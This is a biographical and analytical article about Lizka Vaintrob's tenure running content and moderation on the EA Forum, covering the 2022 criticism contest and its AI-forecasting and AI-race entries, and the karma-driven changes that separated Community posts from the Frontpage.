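# Lizka Vaintrob's work at the EA Forum and its effect on debate about AI risk

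## The EA Forum and Vaintrob's job there

Lizka Vaintrob ran the non-engineering side of the EA Forum from early 2022 until 2024, working for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the site. The Forum is the public discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good and carry them out. They donate to and work on global health, animal welfare and reducing the risk that advanced AI will escape human control. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released during Vaintrob's time there, and arguments about AI risk that had long circulated among specialists reached governments and the general press. She was not an AI researcher, but she helped decide which posts people saw and how they had to behave when they argued.

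### How the Forum works

The Forum opened in 2014 with posts from an older group blog and relaunched in 2018 with new code and a dedicated team, according to the site's topic page, *Effective Altruism Forum*. Anyone can open an account and post. CEA estimated in February 2023 that a little under 10,000 people used the site each month, and that 1,000 to 3,000 of them posted or commented. In a 2023 recruitment notice, *EA Forum: content and moderator positions*, Vaintrob counted about 4,500 people who wrote on the site over a year and said that most people in the EA network had read at least one post there.

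Readers largely determine which posts are prominent by voting on them. Their votes give each post a score, called karma. A vote can be ordinary or strong, up or down, and it counts for more if the voter has earned more karma. The Frontpage, the main list of posts, ranks posts by both karma and age, so a popular post stays visible for longer but eventually sinks. Tags sort posts by topic, and readers can follow a topic or filter it. Posts in the Personal Blog category stay off the Frontpage for anyone who has kept the default settings.

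AI risk comes up on the Forum because people in EA have to weigh it against malaria or factory farming when they choose a career or a charity. LessWrong, which runs on the same software, grew out of an interest in human reasoning and carries more technical and speculative writing on AI. The Alignment Forum is a narrower site for technical research and restricts posting. Because the EA Forum covers many causes, the share of attention AI gets is contentious there. In April 2023, a user named Henry Howard asked in a post's title why almost everything on the front page was about AI safety.

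The Forum had a small staff. The team took questions from users in July 2023 in *AMA* (2023), short for "ask me anything". JP Addison, an engineer and the team's interim head, wrote there that it spent about $2 million a year, three quarters of it on eight full-time employees. Sharang Phadke, the product manager, explained that the budget had been much lower before 2022 and had grown with money from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Most of the staff built or designed software, and Vaintrob was the only one who worked on content.

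### Vaintrob's route into the job and out of it

Vaintrob double-majored in mathematics and comparative literature at Columbia University, according to CEA's staff page, *Senior Content Specialist*. In *About my job* (2023), she recalled thinking that the friend who introduced her to effective altruism was wrong about existential risk from AI in the near future. She also disliked his appeals to "AI safety experts", since she thought people probably became such experts because they already believed in the problem. By 2023 she had changed her mind "pretty significantly" on AI.

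In the summer of 2021 Vaintrob was a research fellow at Rethink Priorities, an EA research organisation, where she wrote her first Forum posts. CEA then hired her for its events team. Within months, her Forum writing and events work led Aaron Gertler, the Content Specialist, to suggest that she apply to succeed him. Gertler's retirement notice appeared on 25 November 2021. Vaintrob introduced herself as his successor on 8 March 2022, in *Hello from the new Content Specialist at CEA*, although on 24 January she had already posted a call for votes in a Forum review of the decade's best writing.

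The end of Vaintrob's tenure, like its start, is hard to date. In July 2023 CEA advertised for a second Content Specialist, who would probably take over most or all of her work within six months. Toby Tremlett joined the content team and by March 2024 was writing the Forum's feature announcements. Vaintrob did not announce her departure until 3 October 2024, in *Announcing my departure from CEA (& sharing assorted notes)*, but by then she had spent some months mostly on other projects. She put her time as Content Specialist at around two years. She directed Forum business to Tremlett, while Addison took over moderation. Tremlett (2025), in *Writing about my job*, lists Gertler and Vaintrob as "ancestors" in the role. Vaintrob has been a researcher at Forethought since 2024, and her Forum profile shows that she has written there about subjects such as the US government's readiness for advanced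 AI and the use of AI tools to reduce existential risk.

### What the duties gave her power over

Vaintrob's job title, "Content Specialist", puzzled people, and she and Addison once tried to think of a better one, with "Forum Gardener" among the options. The job combined several kinds of work, and she had much more control over some than others.

Vaintrob had the most freedom in selecting content. She read and skimmed posts to decide which to feature on the site. She also chose the contents of the weekly Forum Digest, an email with about 10,000 subscribers, and the monthly EA Newsletter, which went to about 59,000, roughly 40% of whom opened it. She sometimes asked others for their views but made the decisions herself.

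She also influenced what people wrote. When someone told her about an interesting idea, she urged them to post it. She gave feedback on drafts, sometimes suggesting a new framing, and offered writing workshops. This influence is hard to trace because writers rarely say in a post who asked for it. Tremlett says one of the satisfactions of the same job is seeing a valuable post that exists because of a nudge.

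Vaintrob ran several events on the Forum, which let her set a subject for many writers at once. They included the 2022 criticism contest and a day for posting unfinished drafts. She credited her colleague Ben West with two large events in 2023, the AI Pause Debate and a fortnight on EA strategy, which he ran with her help.

She had less say over the software. Engineers built the features and the team set priorities together; Vaintrob interviewed users, commented on plans and argued for ideas. She also wrote many of the public announcements, so her byline on one is poor evidence that she made the decision. Some ideas had no visible result. Around New Year 2023 she drafted a brief for a separate AI safety website, anticipating the attention that GPT-4 would bring, and in July 2023 the team was looking into whether people working on AI safety and governance lacked good places to communicate.

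Vaintrob was short of time in every part of the job. She said that the Newsletter deserved a serious overhaul but that she never managed one, because moderation, the Digest and a stream of requests came first. Much of what she did with her powers was maintenance.

### Moderation

When Vaintrob arrived, a few moderators with little time were handling everything from insults to spam, mostly without shared systems. With help from others, she wrote default procedures and message templates, reorganised the team's internal chat, and started a log of past incidents so moderators could look up what the team had done before.

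She also split the work into facilitation and moderation. Facilitation covers the routine tasks of approving new accounts, tagging posts and removing spam. Moderators deal with conduct by warning users, sometimes banning them for a period, and trying to calm arguments before they turn hostile. The spam alone justified a separate group. The team removed about 806 spam accounts in 2021 and about 2,550 in 2022, and by mid-2023 some spammers seemed to be using AI text generators, which made their comments harder to spot. Facilitation also affects who sees a post, because users follow and filter posts by tag.

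In May 2023 the Forum had about four active moderators, who each worked about three hours a week on average. Vaintrob advertised for more at $40 an hour. The selection process included made-up incidents for candidates to resolve. She wanted more people available in weeks when many problems arose at once, and a wider range of views on the team. Three more moderators started that August.

The rules they applied are in *Guide to norms on the Forum*, which Vaintrob began in April 2022 and other staff have since edited. It requires writers to be kind, honest and on topic. It also sets rules for voting, which orders the posts on the Frontpage. It forbids users to vote on one post with several accounts or to vote en masse against a person, and it asks them not to recruit friends or colleagues to vote. Vaintrob wrote a separate post about that last request in May 2023.

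Vaintrob and another member of staff wrote an internal handbook on how moderators should use their discretion, and Addison published part of it as *Some moderation team principles* (2025). It treats too much moderation as a danger comparable to too little, because users who fear arbitrary warnings stop criticising things. Moderators were to ask themselves whether a comment bothered them only because it attacked something they liked. They could issue warnings alone but had to consult the team before banning anyone. Addison noted that these were aspirations. A written policy on moderators' conflicts of interest came only in July 2025, after Vaintrob had left (Cheng 2025, *EA Forum moderator conflict of interest policy*).

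Few of the rules concern AI as a topic. Under a policy that Gertler announced in 2020, posts that campaign for a political candidate go to Personal Blog, but posts on policy questions directly connected to EA's main causes can stay on the Frontpage, so arguments about AI regulation can too. The guide's section on AI covers bots and AI-assisted writing. Bots must have "(bot)" in their names, and moderators may ban poor ones without hesitation. People may use AI to help write posts under their own names.

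One moderation decision affected the debate about AI risk. In August 2023 a user posted a long attack on Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the best-known writers to warn of catastrophe from AI, calling him badly overconfident about consciousness, decision theory and much else. Vaintrob posted a note that criticised the post's inflammatory language and said the moderators had moved it to Personal Blog because its connection to doing good was unclear. Readers objected that Yudkowsky's reliability mattered to EA because many people in it took their views on AI partly from him. Vaintrob conceded that the note was bad and moved the post back, though she still wanted to discourage rhetorical attacks. Another moderator had proposed the move, and she had agreed too hastily. Her mistake looks more like a result of overwork than an attempt to protect an ally. The move probably did little to hide the post, which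 drew about two hundred comments and was already in the Community section, where she believed the Personal Blog label changed nothing.

Moderation took little of Vaintrob's time, but she found it draining. Some weeks were quiet, while others had a serious incident every day. In bad periods she checked the Forum when she woke up and again before she slept, even on weekends, and she could think about an open case for days. Looking for the worst comments made it harder to enjoy the good ones. She thought the work had probably damaged some of her personal relationships. During her worst stretch, the only other active moderators were West and Lorenzo Buonanno, who had joined five days before the collapse of FTX, whose founder had been a major donor to EA causes. In 2023, West judged in *Ben West's shortform* that the Forum was in a better state than when FTX went bankrupt.

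### Influence and impartiality

Vaintrob recalled in her departure post that users often treated the wording of an announcement, the contents of a Digest or the handling of an incident as part of a CEA plan to steer the community. She thought they greatly overestimated how much influence CEA's staff had and wanted, and how much staff coordinated. Teams worked largely independently and often disagreed. She did not deny that some staff decisions affect how the movement develops. The closest thing to a coordinated plan she could recall was in late 2023, when staff from several teams agreed to give charitable giving more visibility and she ran Forum events to help do so.

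That is a believable answer to the charge of a plot, especially since it includes the nearest counterexample. But Addison had told users in 2023 that the Forum was, in his view, "the largest lever we have over EA culture", and it could influence that culture without anyone planning it. Vaintrob allowed for this in a footnote. She wrote that claiming CEA's staff have hidden intentions is different from suggesting that they lean in some predictable direction, for instance towards projects they have worked on, or because of the kind of person CEA selects. She was answering only the first claim, but the second is more serious for AI. If the people who choose posts tend to find AI risk more important than their readers do, their honest judgements of quality could favour it week after week without anyone intending it.

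Trying to be impartial also made it harder for Vaintrob to form her own views. She sometimes felt she had to prove beyond doubt that her opinions, including those on which causes matter most, played no part in her work, and she thinks she sometimes "flinched" from inconvenient beliefs as a result. Mediating between camps made it harder still to form a view. It is difficult to say how this would affect her choice of posts. Someone anxious to seem neutral might feature less of what she privately favours, or might avoid finding out what she favours, which would leave her bias in place and unexamined. In September 2023 Vaintrob was working on a short write-up of how CEA's staff ranked the various causes. The selection effect she conceded in her footnote had also made her distrust AI safety experts when she was a student.

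## The 2022 criticism contest and its entries on AI

On 25 March 2022, less than three weeks after introducing herself as Content Specialist, Vaintrob announced plans for a contest that would pay people for criticising effective altruism. She planned it with Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Joshua Teperowski Monrad, who worked on biosecurity at Effective Giving, an organisation that advises donors. In *Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming* (2022), the three wrote that good criticism was probably scarcer than it should be, and they asked readers to comment before they fixed the rules. Moorhouse had already argued for such a contest in a list of project ideas, but one of Vaintrob's fellow judges later credited her with leading it.

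### The rules

Some early readers disliked the requirement that entries be "critical". Ryan Carey pointed out that people writing for a critique prize have to conclude that their target is bad, even if their research suggests otherwise. Moorhouse agreed. *Announcing a contest* (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, 1 June 2022) set out the full rules, under which an entry that checked a piece of work and found it broadly right could still count as critical.

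The organisers offered $100,000 in prizes. The money came from FTX's charitable fund, the FTX Future Fund, through a regranting programme that let chosen individuals hand out grants. CEA helped coordinate the judges, but the Forum did not sponsor the prize.

Judges were to assess how far an entry had changed their minds about something important, and could count either a new best guess or a large shift in confidence. The organisers also listed seven desirable qualities. Entries should take a questioning stance, deal with issues that matter for doing good, and where possible recommend a specific action or change of belief. Entrants should be open about their expertise and confidence, check for existing replies, offer something new, and concentrate on a few arguments or texts. No entry had to meet all seven. The organisers also promised not to favour arguments for caution over arguments for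 haste.

At least two judges read each entry, and no judge could veto a winner. An entry could therefore win if a few judges strongly supported it, even if others thought it was wrong. This mattered most for entries that attacked EA's basic ideas.

### Judging and prizes

The contest drew 341 submissions. The organisers disqualified about 45, usually because they predated the March cutoff. The judges cast nearly 800 votes, between two and three per entry on average, and chose about 60 finalists. Every entry that won $5,000 or more had at least four votes, but some of the smaller winners had only two, so two judges could decide a $1,000 prize.

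The judges named 31 winning entries on 1 October 2022 and awarded $120,000 in total. Alex Bates received $25,000 for two linked posts on how the charity evaluator GiveWell models cost-effectiveness. Jennifer Lin and Lukas Gloor received $20,000 each, Gloor for an essay on population ethics. Seven runners-up received $5,000 each, and twenty honourable mentions received $1,000 each. The organisers had also offered a $100,000 prize for work likely to cause a major change of course in EA, but nobody won it.

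Two of the 31 entries, Lin's review of a forecast and a runner-up essay by Haydn Belfield on technological races, were directly about AI. Together they won $25,000, about a fifth of the prize money. Two honourable mentions dealt with existential risk in general. David Thorstad built a model of the value of the future and worked out what people must assume to reach certain conclusions about it. The judges were so impressed by one reader's reply to Thorstad that they paid its author $1,000 from the Forum team's budget. Eli Lifland criticised the growing habit of arguing for work on existential risk without mentioning the moral value of future people. The judges agreed that the habit involved serious mistakes but thought Lifland's numbers were too rough to support such firm conclusions.

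### Lin on forecasting AI

Lin criticized a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in EA. Cotra asked when an AI project might be able to afford enough computation to train a "transformative model", which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains as a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Forecasting Transformative AI* on his blog Cold Takes that Cotra's method was the best available way to estimate the date. The blogger Scott Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) that Open Philanthropy probably held most of the money in AI safety, so the report could affect millions of dollars in grants.

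Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would need. Nobody knew, so she took guesses from biology, which she called anchors. Three assume a model that uses about as much computing power as a human brain, and they differ in how far ahead it must learn to plan, from seconds to years. Another is the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up, and another bases the model's size on the amount of information in the human genome. The largest, the evolution anchor, is the computation performed by all animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans, roughly 10⁴¹ operations. For comparison, GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and combined them into a probability distribution.

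She then estimated how much computation developers would have in each future year, by multiplying three quantities:

effective computation = spending × operations per dollar × efficiency of algorithms

Cotra compared this with the distribution of requirements to get a probability of transformative AI for each year. She estimated a 10% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by the early 2050s.

Jennifer Lin (2022), in *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, doubted that the architectures of the time could be scaled up to this level. Part of the argument concerns feedforward networks, a simple type in which information passes through once from input to output. Training may never find the right function, even though a large enough feedforward network can in principle approximate almost any function, which some people take as evidence that bigger networks will eventually do anything. Lin gave the example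 that a feedforward network trained only on sums of numbers up to a certain length does not learn to add longer ones, although a network that adds correctly could exist. Lin argued that in practice such networks search only a limited class of solutions and have no memory in which to carry out a longer calculation.

A reader objected that other architectures, including those used for text, do not have the same limits. Lin agreed, and said the aim had been to show how someone might prove limits for other architectures, given a good enough theory of them. The same reader quickly searched Cotra's report and found no mention of the approximation theorem that Lin was arguing against. This part of the review was therefore more a response to a common reason for optimism about scaling than to Cotra.

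Lin's doubt about the evolution anchor addressed the report's own reasoning more directly. The anchor is useful as a ceiling because, if evolution produced intelligence with that much computation, developers could at worst copy evolution and would not need more. But they would first have to choose a range of designs to search, which might be too narrow to contain one that works or too broad for them ever to find it. Lin pointed out that nobody knew how to choose a range that avoided both problems, so the ceiling might not hold.

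Another reader thought the dispute depended on how likely it was that the brain has some "special sauce" that current algorithms lack and a simulated evolution would miss. This reader guessed that Lin put the chance at about 50% and Cotra at about 10%, and the reader considered even 5% generous. Lin accepted the description and replied that as long as nobody can estimate this probability well, people who think it is high have little reason to be persuaded by the rest of Cotra's calculation.

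The judges praised Lin for challenging central assumptions of a standard reference and for being frank about what remained unclear. They complained that the review concentrated on which arguments could be made rigorous and said little about how likely small extensions of current architectures were to be enough. People who had to make decisions in the meantime needed some answer to that.

Developments since then have mostly counted against Lin's view of scaling. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, Alexander found that progress since 2020 had come from more computation and better use of it, without a change of paradigm. AI could then nearly handle tasks that take a person a day, and by December it often finished software tasks of that length. The main break in the trend came around 2024, when developers began letting models compute for longer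 before answering. This gave models some of what Lin had said feedforward networks lack, but it built on existing architectures. The doubt about the evolution anchor remains untested because developers have not needed to imitate evolution.

Cotra's date now looks too late, and Lin's doubts would have made it later still. Alexander traces most of the error to algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year when Cotra had expected about 30%. Effective computation therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Going from GPT-3's 10²³ operations to the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ would take about 32 years at the expected rate, but about 17 and a half at the actual rate. Lin was right that one poorly known quantity could dominate the forecast, but it turned out to be a different quantity. The method is still in dispute. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues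 that the hard part was always estimating how much computation advanced AI requires, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong.

### Belfield on imagined races

Haydn Belfield warned in *Are you really in a race?* (2022) that people who worry about AI could make it more dangerous by helping start a race. He compared them with two groups of scientists who had feared nuclear weapons and then helped build up the American arsenal.

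Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to start an atomic programme because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. But in June 1942 the Nazis decided against a crash programme. They expected it to take too long to affect the war, and they needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The Manhattan Project continued, at a peak annual cost of 0.4% of US national income. Belfield thinks it plausible that the scientists' advocacy brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade.

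Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked at the RAND Corporation in the late 1950s, when secret estimates predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. Such a force could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground, so Ellsberg and his colleagues worked urgently to deter a surprise attack. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, when the United States had about forty. Belfield estimates that the false alarm brought the missile build-up forward by around five years.

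Belfield also saw a social resemblance between RAND's analysts and people in AI safety. The analysts worked at all hours, talked of nothing but their work and believed they were saving the world. Ellsberg and a young colleague stayed out of the pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect. Belfield had heard people in AI safety say the same about their own pensions.

Belfield foresaw the danger of an "AGI gap", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. People who had spent years warning about AI would come to believe that a reckless rival, most likely China, might get there first. They would then support an American crash programme, which at the Manhattan Project's share of national income would cost about $84 billion a year. If the rival was not racing, the programme would mainly speed up a technology that nobody had made safe. Belfield wanted people to look for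 evidence first, for example by tracking computing power and government spending, or by noticing when top researchers stop publishing. He also told them to be wary of secrecy, which had kept both mistakes from being corrected. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after learning that there was no German bomb to deter, and officials threatened him with deportation if he told his colleagues why. Finally, Belfield advised scientists to remember that a crash programme cannot succeed without them.

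Readers raised good objections. One thought Belfield was judging with hindsight, because a Nazi bomb would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of one justified the project. Belfield had already granted that the scientists were arguably right to start, and he answered that the American build-ups continued after the Americans learned the truth in 1944 and 1961. Another reader complained that Belfield had drawn his lessons from two cases that fitted them and mentioned only in passing that governments have also underestimated rivals. The United States expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, and it took four years. Belfield conceded that he had not shown which mistake is more common. He had wanted to give machine learning researchers a memorable story that would make them check whether a race was real. The essay supports that modest aim, but it is not good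 evidence that most races are imaginary.

The judges liked the clear account of how well-meaning people could contribute to a catastrophe. They found its advice to EA vague and were unsure how far people in the movement already understood it.

### Effects of the AI entries

The contest may not have prompted either winning entry on AI. Lin wrote the review in April 2022 and Belfield's essay was on the Forum by late May, both before the rules came out. The March notice could have encouraged them, but Belfield credited a conversation with a colleague. The contest did help publicise Lin's review. Lin had delayed posting it on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum until a companion piece was ready, but when a reader of the results asked where it could be discussed, Lin promised to post it within a week.

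At least one judge became less convinced by the evolution anchor as a prediction of transformative AI by 2100, the kind of change of mind the rules had asked for. A later report, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, lists Lin's point about the range of designs as a reason to raise Cotra's estimate but gives no number. Neither Cotra nor Open Philanthropy appears to have announced any change because of the review. By 2022 Cotra had moved her forecast to about 2040, in the opposite direction from Lin's argument.

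Belfield's essay has been cited for longer. Forum and LessWrong posts linked to it in December 2022, on slowing AI down, and in November 2024, on American hawks' talk of an arms race with China. Also in November 2024, a comment linked to it in response to news that a US government commission wanted a Manhattan Project-style programme for AI, which was close to the situation Belfield had feared. These links show that people remembered the essay when the subject came up, but not that it changed a decision.

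One of the smaller winners outside AI had a much clearer effect. It argued that GiveWell should assume that the benefits of deworming fade over time. A GiveWell researcher agreed that this would lower the estimated value of deworming, and said that an earlier correction would have redirected between $2 million and $8 million in grants. GiveWell had published a model whose numbers outsiders could correct, while most claims about AI risk had no such model and no single organisation that could accept a correction.

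### Objections to the contest

Zvi Mowshowitz (2022), in *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, criticised the rules while the contest was still open. He liked the question of whether an entry had changed a judge's mind and thought the judges should ask nothing else. He thought that by adding seven qualities to look for, the organisers had told writers to stay within EA's framework. He objected to the preference for constructive criticism, since people often silence critics by demanding a solution along with the problem. He also read the passage about entries that end up agreeing with their target as a hint that real disagreement was unwelcome. The organisers had included it to satisfy Carey and others, who feared the contest would reward negativity. Mowshowitz listed 21 assumptions he thought EA did not want people to question, including utilitarianism and the emphasis on what can be measured.

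The judges gave Mowshowitz an honourable mention. They praised the list as a starting point for discussion, although many of them disagreed with it and found the essay long and convoluted. Alexander recalled on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) that he had argued nearly the reverse, that organisations welcome sweeping criticism of their paradigm and use it to deflect complaints about specific things they have done.

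The results gave Mowshowitz some support. By one later count, only four of the 31 winners criticised effective altruism as such. One judge, who identified as a leftist and a non-consequentialist, regretted the lack of well-informed critiques from the left and thought an entry on demographics and power in EA should have won at least $5,000. The same judge praised James Fodor's critique of scenarios in which AI takes over the world, and agreed that such scenarios were often too quick and subjective. Fodor won nothing, and it is unclear how close he came because the organisers did not publish the list of finalists. He challenged the idea that advanced AI is dangerous more directly than the two winning entries on AI, which accepted that it could be and argued about when it would arrive and how people should respond.

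Gavin Leech (2022), another judge, read 170 entries and offered a defence in *What I learned from the criticism contest*. He argued that fundamental criticism rarely persuades people as they read it. It changes what they notice afterwards, and after about three years they think differently and have forgotten why. If so, a contest judged within a month of its deadline will tend to miss the deepest entries, whatever its organisers want. Leech also blamed the judges' own weaknesses, but to a lesser extent.

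Vaintrob returned to the complaint in her 2024 departure post. She wrote that she was interested in hard-hitting and foundational criticism, though she thought it was harder to do well, and that some people had made false assumptions about her intentions. Her answer is believable, but it does not refute Mowshowitz's main point, which was about the signals that the rules gave to writers. He had said that he did not think the organisers were discouraging deep criticism on purpose.

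The panel was also open to question. Four of the thirteen original judges worked for CEA or sat on its board, and another was chief of staff at Open Philanthropy. When one of the CEA employees stepped down, the organisers added Bruce Tsai and Aaron Gertler, Vaintrob's predecessor. Judges withdrew from entries where they had a conflict of interest, and critiques of both CEA and Open Philanthropy won $5,000. This is good evidence that the panel would reward attacks on its members' employers, but weaker evidence that people so involved in EA could recognise a good argument against the whole movement.

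The entry that looks most important in hindsight did not win a prize. Its author, writing as Sven Rone, argued that EA's dependence on rich donors, above all Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, gave it a reason to adopt views that suited them. Rone pointed to the favourable coverage of Bankman-Fried by 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation. One judge recommended the entry to readers after the results came out but had been unsure about including it. FTX collapsed about six weeks later, and a commenter on Mowshowitz's essay wrote that the contest had done nothing to stop the catastrophe. A prize for Rone's entry is unlikely to have uncovered what FTX had done with its customers' money, because the entry was about incentives and flattering publicity, but it might have led more people to ask about Bankman-Fried, whose fund was paying for the prizes.

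## What readers were shown: the front page, curated posts and the digest

FTX's collapse in November 2022 set off months of argument on the Forum about what was wrong with effective altruism, and new scandals kept it going into 2023. In January, Vaintrob and Ben West, who then led the Forum's team, argued that such posts would get too much attention even in a quiet year. They blamed karma, which they thought scores posts too highly when everyone has an opinion on them.

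### Why karma favours some subjects

Forecasters, animal advocates and AI researchers read different specialist posts, but they all belong to the EA community and feel able to judge posts about it. Because most votes on the Forum are upvotes, posts that more people feel able to vote on usually end up with more karma. The same applies to posts on any subject that takes no expertise. Vaintrob and West linked this to bike-shedding. The term comes from an imaginary committee that spends longer discussing a bicycle shed than a nuclear power station because everyone understands sheds.

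Karma also keeps a post on the Frontpage longer, so an early lead tends to grow. In this invented example, a technical post about AI and a post about the EA community go up the same morning, and every vote is worth one point.

| | Technical AI post | Community post |
|---|---|---|
| Readers on day 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Votes on day 1 | 45 up, 5 down | 175 up, 75 down |
| Karma after day 1 | 40 | 100 |
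| Readers on day 2 | 300 | 800 |
| Karma after day 2 | 52 | 180 |
| Readers on day 3 | 50 | 600 |
| Karma after day 3 | 54 | 240 |

One reader in 20 votes on the technical post, and one in four votes on the community post. Of those who vote, 90% like the technical post and only 70% like the community post, but the community post still ends the first day with two and a half times as much karma. The Frontpage then shows it to more people, who vote at the same rates. By the end of the third day it has more than four times the technical post's karma, and many people who would have valued the technical post have never seen it.

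Vaintrob and West pointed out that all ten of the highest-karma posts of 2022 were Community posts, although Community posts received less than a third of the year's karma. A reader who judged the Forum by its top posts would conclude that its users mostly discussed their own community. Vaintrob and West also worried that someone who got a few polite replies to a post about randomised trials, and then a lot of karma for a quick complaint about the site's font, might start to believe that the font mattered more.

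These figures show that a list of top posts gives a distorted picture of the Forum. They are weaker evidence that readers overrated the posts, since people had good reason to read about the FTX crisis, the worst in EA's history, at the end of 2022. But FTX doesn't fully explain the pattern. Vaintrob later skimmed the top posts of other years and found the same pattern in 2019 and 2023, to some extent in 2021, and less in 2020.

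One reader thought the karma system was fine, because she could rely on high-karma posts to be interesting and possible for a non-specialist to follow. Vaintrob replied that she did not need karma to measure a post's importance. She cared about karma mainly because it ordered the posts on the Frontpage, and she wanted people to see the ones they would find most useful.

### Moving the Community posts

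The Forum had tried to contain these posts before. In 2019 they had their own page. Once the site had tags, Aaron Gertler and a colleague replaced that page with a penalty that made Community posts sink faster on the Frontpage. By 2022 the penalty was 25 points of karma, which had become much less effective because posts were getting more votes. It halved the score of a post with 50 points but took only a twelfth from one with 300. In June 2022 the team switched to a percentage, set at 50% for new accounts and logged-out readers. Even a 50% penalty would not have changed the order in the invented example, because the community post's 100 points would count as 50, still more than the technical post's 40.

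In October 2022 the team began testing subforums, small spaces for single subjects. It opened four, on effective giving, bioethics, software development and forecasting, but none on AI. Hardly anyone used them. People also posted most of the same material to the Frontpage, and the informal conversations the team had hoped for rarely started. Some users never learned that the subforums existed.

The team closed the subforums on 10 February 2023 and announced a larger change in *"Community" posts have their own section, subforums are closing, and more* (2023), which Vaintrob wrote with Sharang Phadke and a colleague called Clifford. For about a month, Community posts would appear three at a time in a separate section lower on the Frontpage instead of in the main list. Comments on them would also disappear from the page's feed of recent discussion. Readers could reverse both changes in their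 settings. Only moderators and facilitators could apply or remove the Community tag, because the team expected some authors to want to avoid it.

Instead of subforums, the team built "core topic" pages for broad subjects, which it chose by looking at clusters of popular tags. Each page had recent posts on one tab and an encyclopaedia-style description of the subject on another. In March the team added tabs to the Frontpage so that readers could see only the posts about a single core topic.

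Vaintrob made the public case for separating Community posts, though she was "quite worried about it initially", partly because she suspected the complaints about them came from an unrepresentative group of users. Her colleagues' arguments eventually persuaded her to try it. Clifford worked on the section, and other colleagues designed and built the new pages.

### What the test found

Vaintrob, the designer Agnes Stenlund and colleagues reported the results on 21 March in *Design changes & the community section* (2023). The team had interviewed at least 20 users, some of them at EA conferences, and collected 45 survey responses. On a scale from 1 to 7 (most positive), 73% of respondents rated the change 5 or higher and 16% rated it 3 or lower. Total engagement with the Forum was 7% lower than in the previous month, and engagement with Community posts was 8% lower. Both drops were within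 limits the team had set beforehand. The team kept the section but collapsed it by default, so readers had to click to open it. From April they could hide it completely.

A user named Joshua Blake pointed out that comparing engagement before and after a change cannot show what the change caused. The weeks before the test were full of scandal, and traffic might have fallen anyway as people tired of it. Or the section might have reduced interest in Community posts while a new scandal raised it again. To tell these apart, the team would have needed to keep a randomly chosen control group of users on the old Frontpage during the same weeks. Both groups would have seen the same news, so the news could not have caused any difference between them.

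Addison liked such experiments and thought the Forum ran too few of them. In April the team ran one on a different change, giving a third of users a Frontpage that put more weight on karma for people who visited rarely. A randomised test of the Community section would have been harder to interpret, because both groups would have voted and commented on the same posts. Any effect the section had on the mood of a discussion would have reached the control group too.

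The figures are also odd if taken at face value. If Community posts had taken up 40% of people's time on the Forum before the test, falls of 8% and 7% would have left their share at about 39.6%. Another user, Ben Millwood, noticed that people said they liked the change because it kept them away from posts they regretted reading, but seemed to be spending nearly as much time on those posts as before. The section may have made the Forum more pleasant without much changing what people read, at least in its first weeks.

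By July, Vaintrob thought the section had probably reduced engagement with Community posts, though a lack of big news might have been the cause. She also believed the Forum had become healthier, and cited the share of karma that came from downvotes. A user called Jason replied that a run of scandals would produce downvotes on any site and that calmer news would reduce them. She accepted that she had not been comparing the Forum with how it was before FTX, and that she did not know what would have happened without the section.

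### Whether the section hid criticism

People were suspicious of the timing, because staff at an organisation central to the movement were moving discussion of the movement further down the page three months after FTX collapsed. One user wrote that if people were drawn to arguments about the community, those arguments were what was on their minds, and that putting them elsewhere would make some people feel silenced. Another feared that criticism of EA would get "second-class status".

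Vaintrob had thought this was the most likely reason they would have to reverse the change. In March she and her colleagues answered that Community posts were still consistently the most viewed on the site, and that a discussion of a *TIME* article about sexual harassment in EA had received 159 comments. She admitted that not hampering important conversations was a low bar. She also tracked subjects that people had raised with her privately but not on the Forum, and most of them came up during that summer's fortnight on EA strategy.

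The team also considered exempting organisations' updates about their own work from the Community category, as some readers were sorry to lose these from the main list. It rejected the idea because an organisation's account of itself would then have appeared above other people's criticism of it. This is fairly good evidence that the staff were not trying to protect organisations like their own.

Even so, the rule affected some kinds of criticism more than others. An argument against an idea, such as the claim that AI is likely to escape human control, belonged in the main list, but an argument about how people in EA had come to believe it could count as Community. The long attack on Yudkowsky, for instance, was in the Community section. Sceptics who questioned the experts' reliability, as Vaintrob once had, were therefore more likely to lose visibility than those who kept to technical claims.

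After leaving the Forum's team, Vaintrob agreed in a reply collected in *All of Lizka's Comments + Replies* that the boundary "is (and has always been) fuzzy" and said this still bothered her. Julia Wise, who also worked at CEA, added that the separation could not simply have been a reaction to FTX, since the Forum had kept Community posts on their own page in 2019. The team's explanation of the June 2022 penalty supports Wise, because it already included the argument about karma. A staff member who sorted posts doubted that the section buried anything, since fewer Community posts appear each day and each stays in view longer. Another acknowledged that newcomers were less likely to see Community posts and said this was intended.

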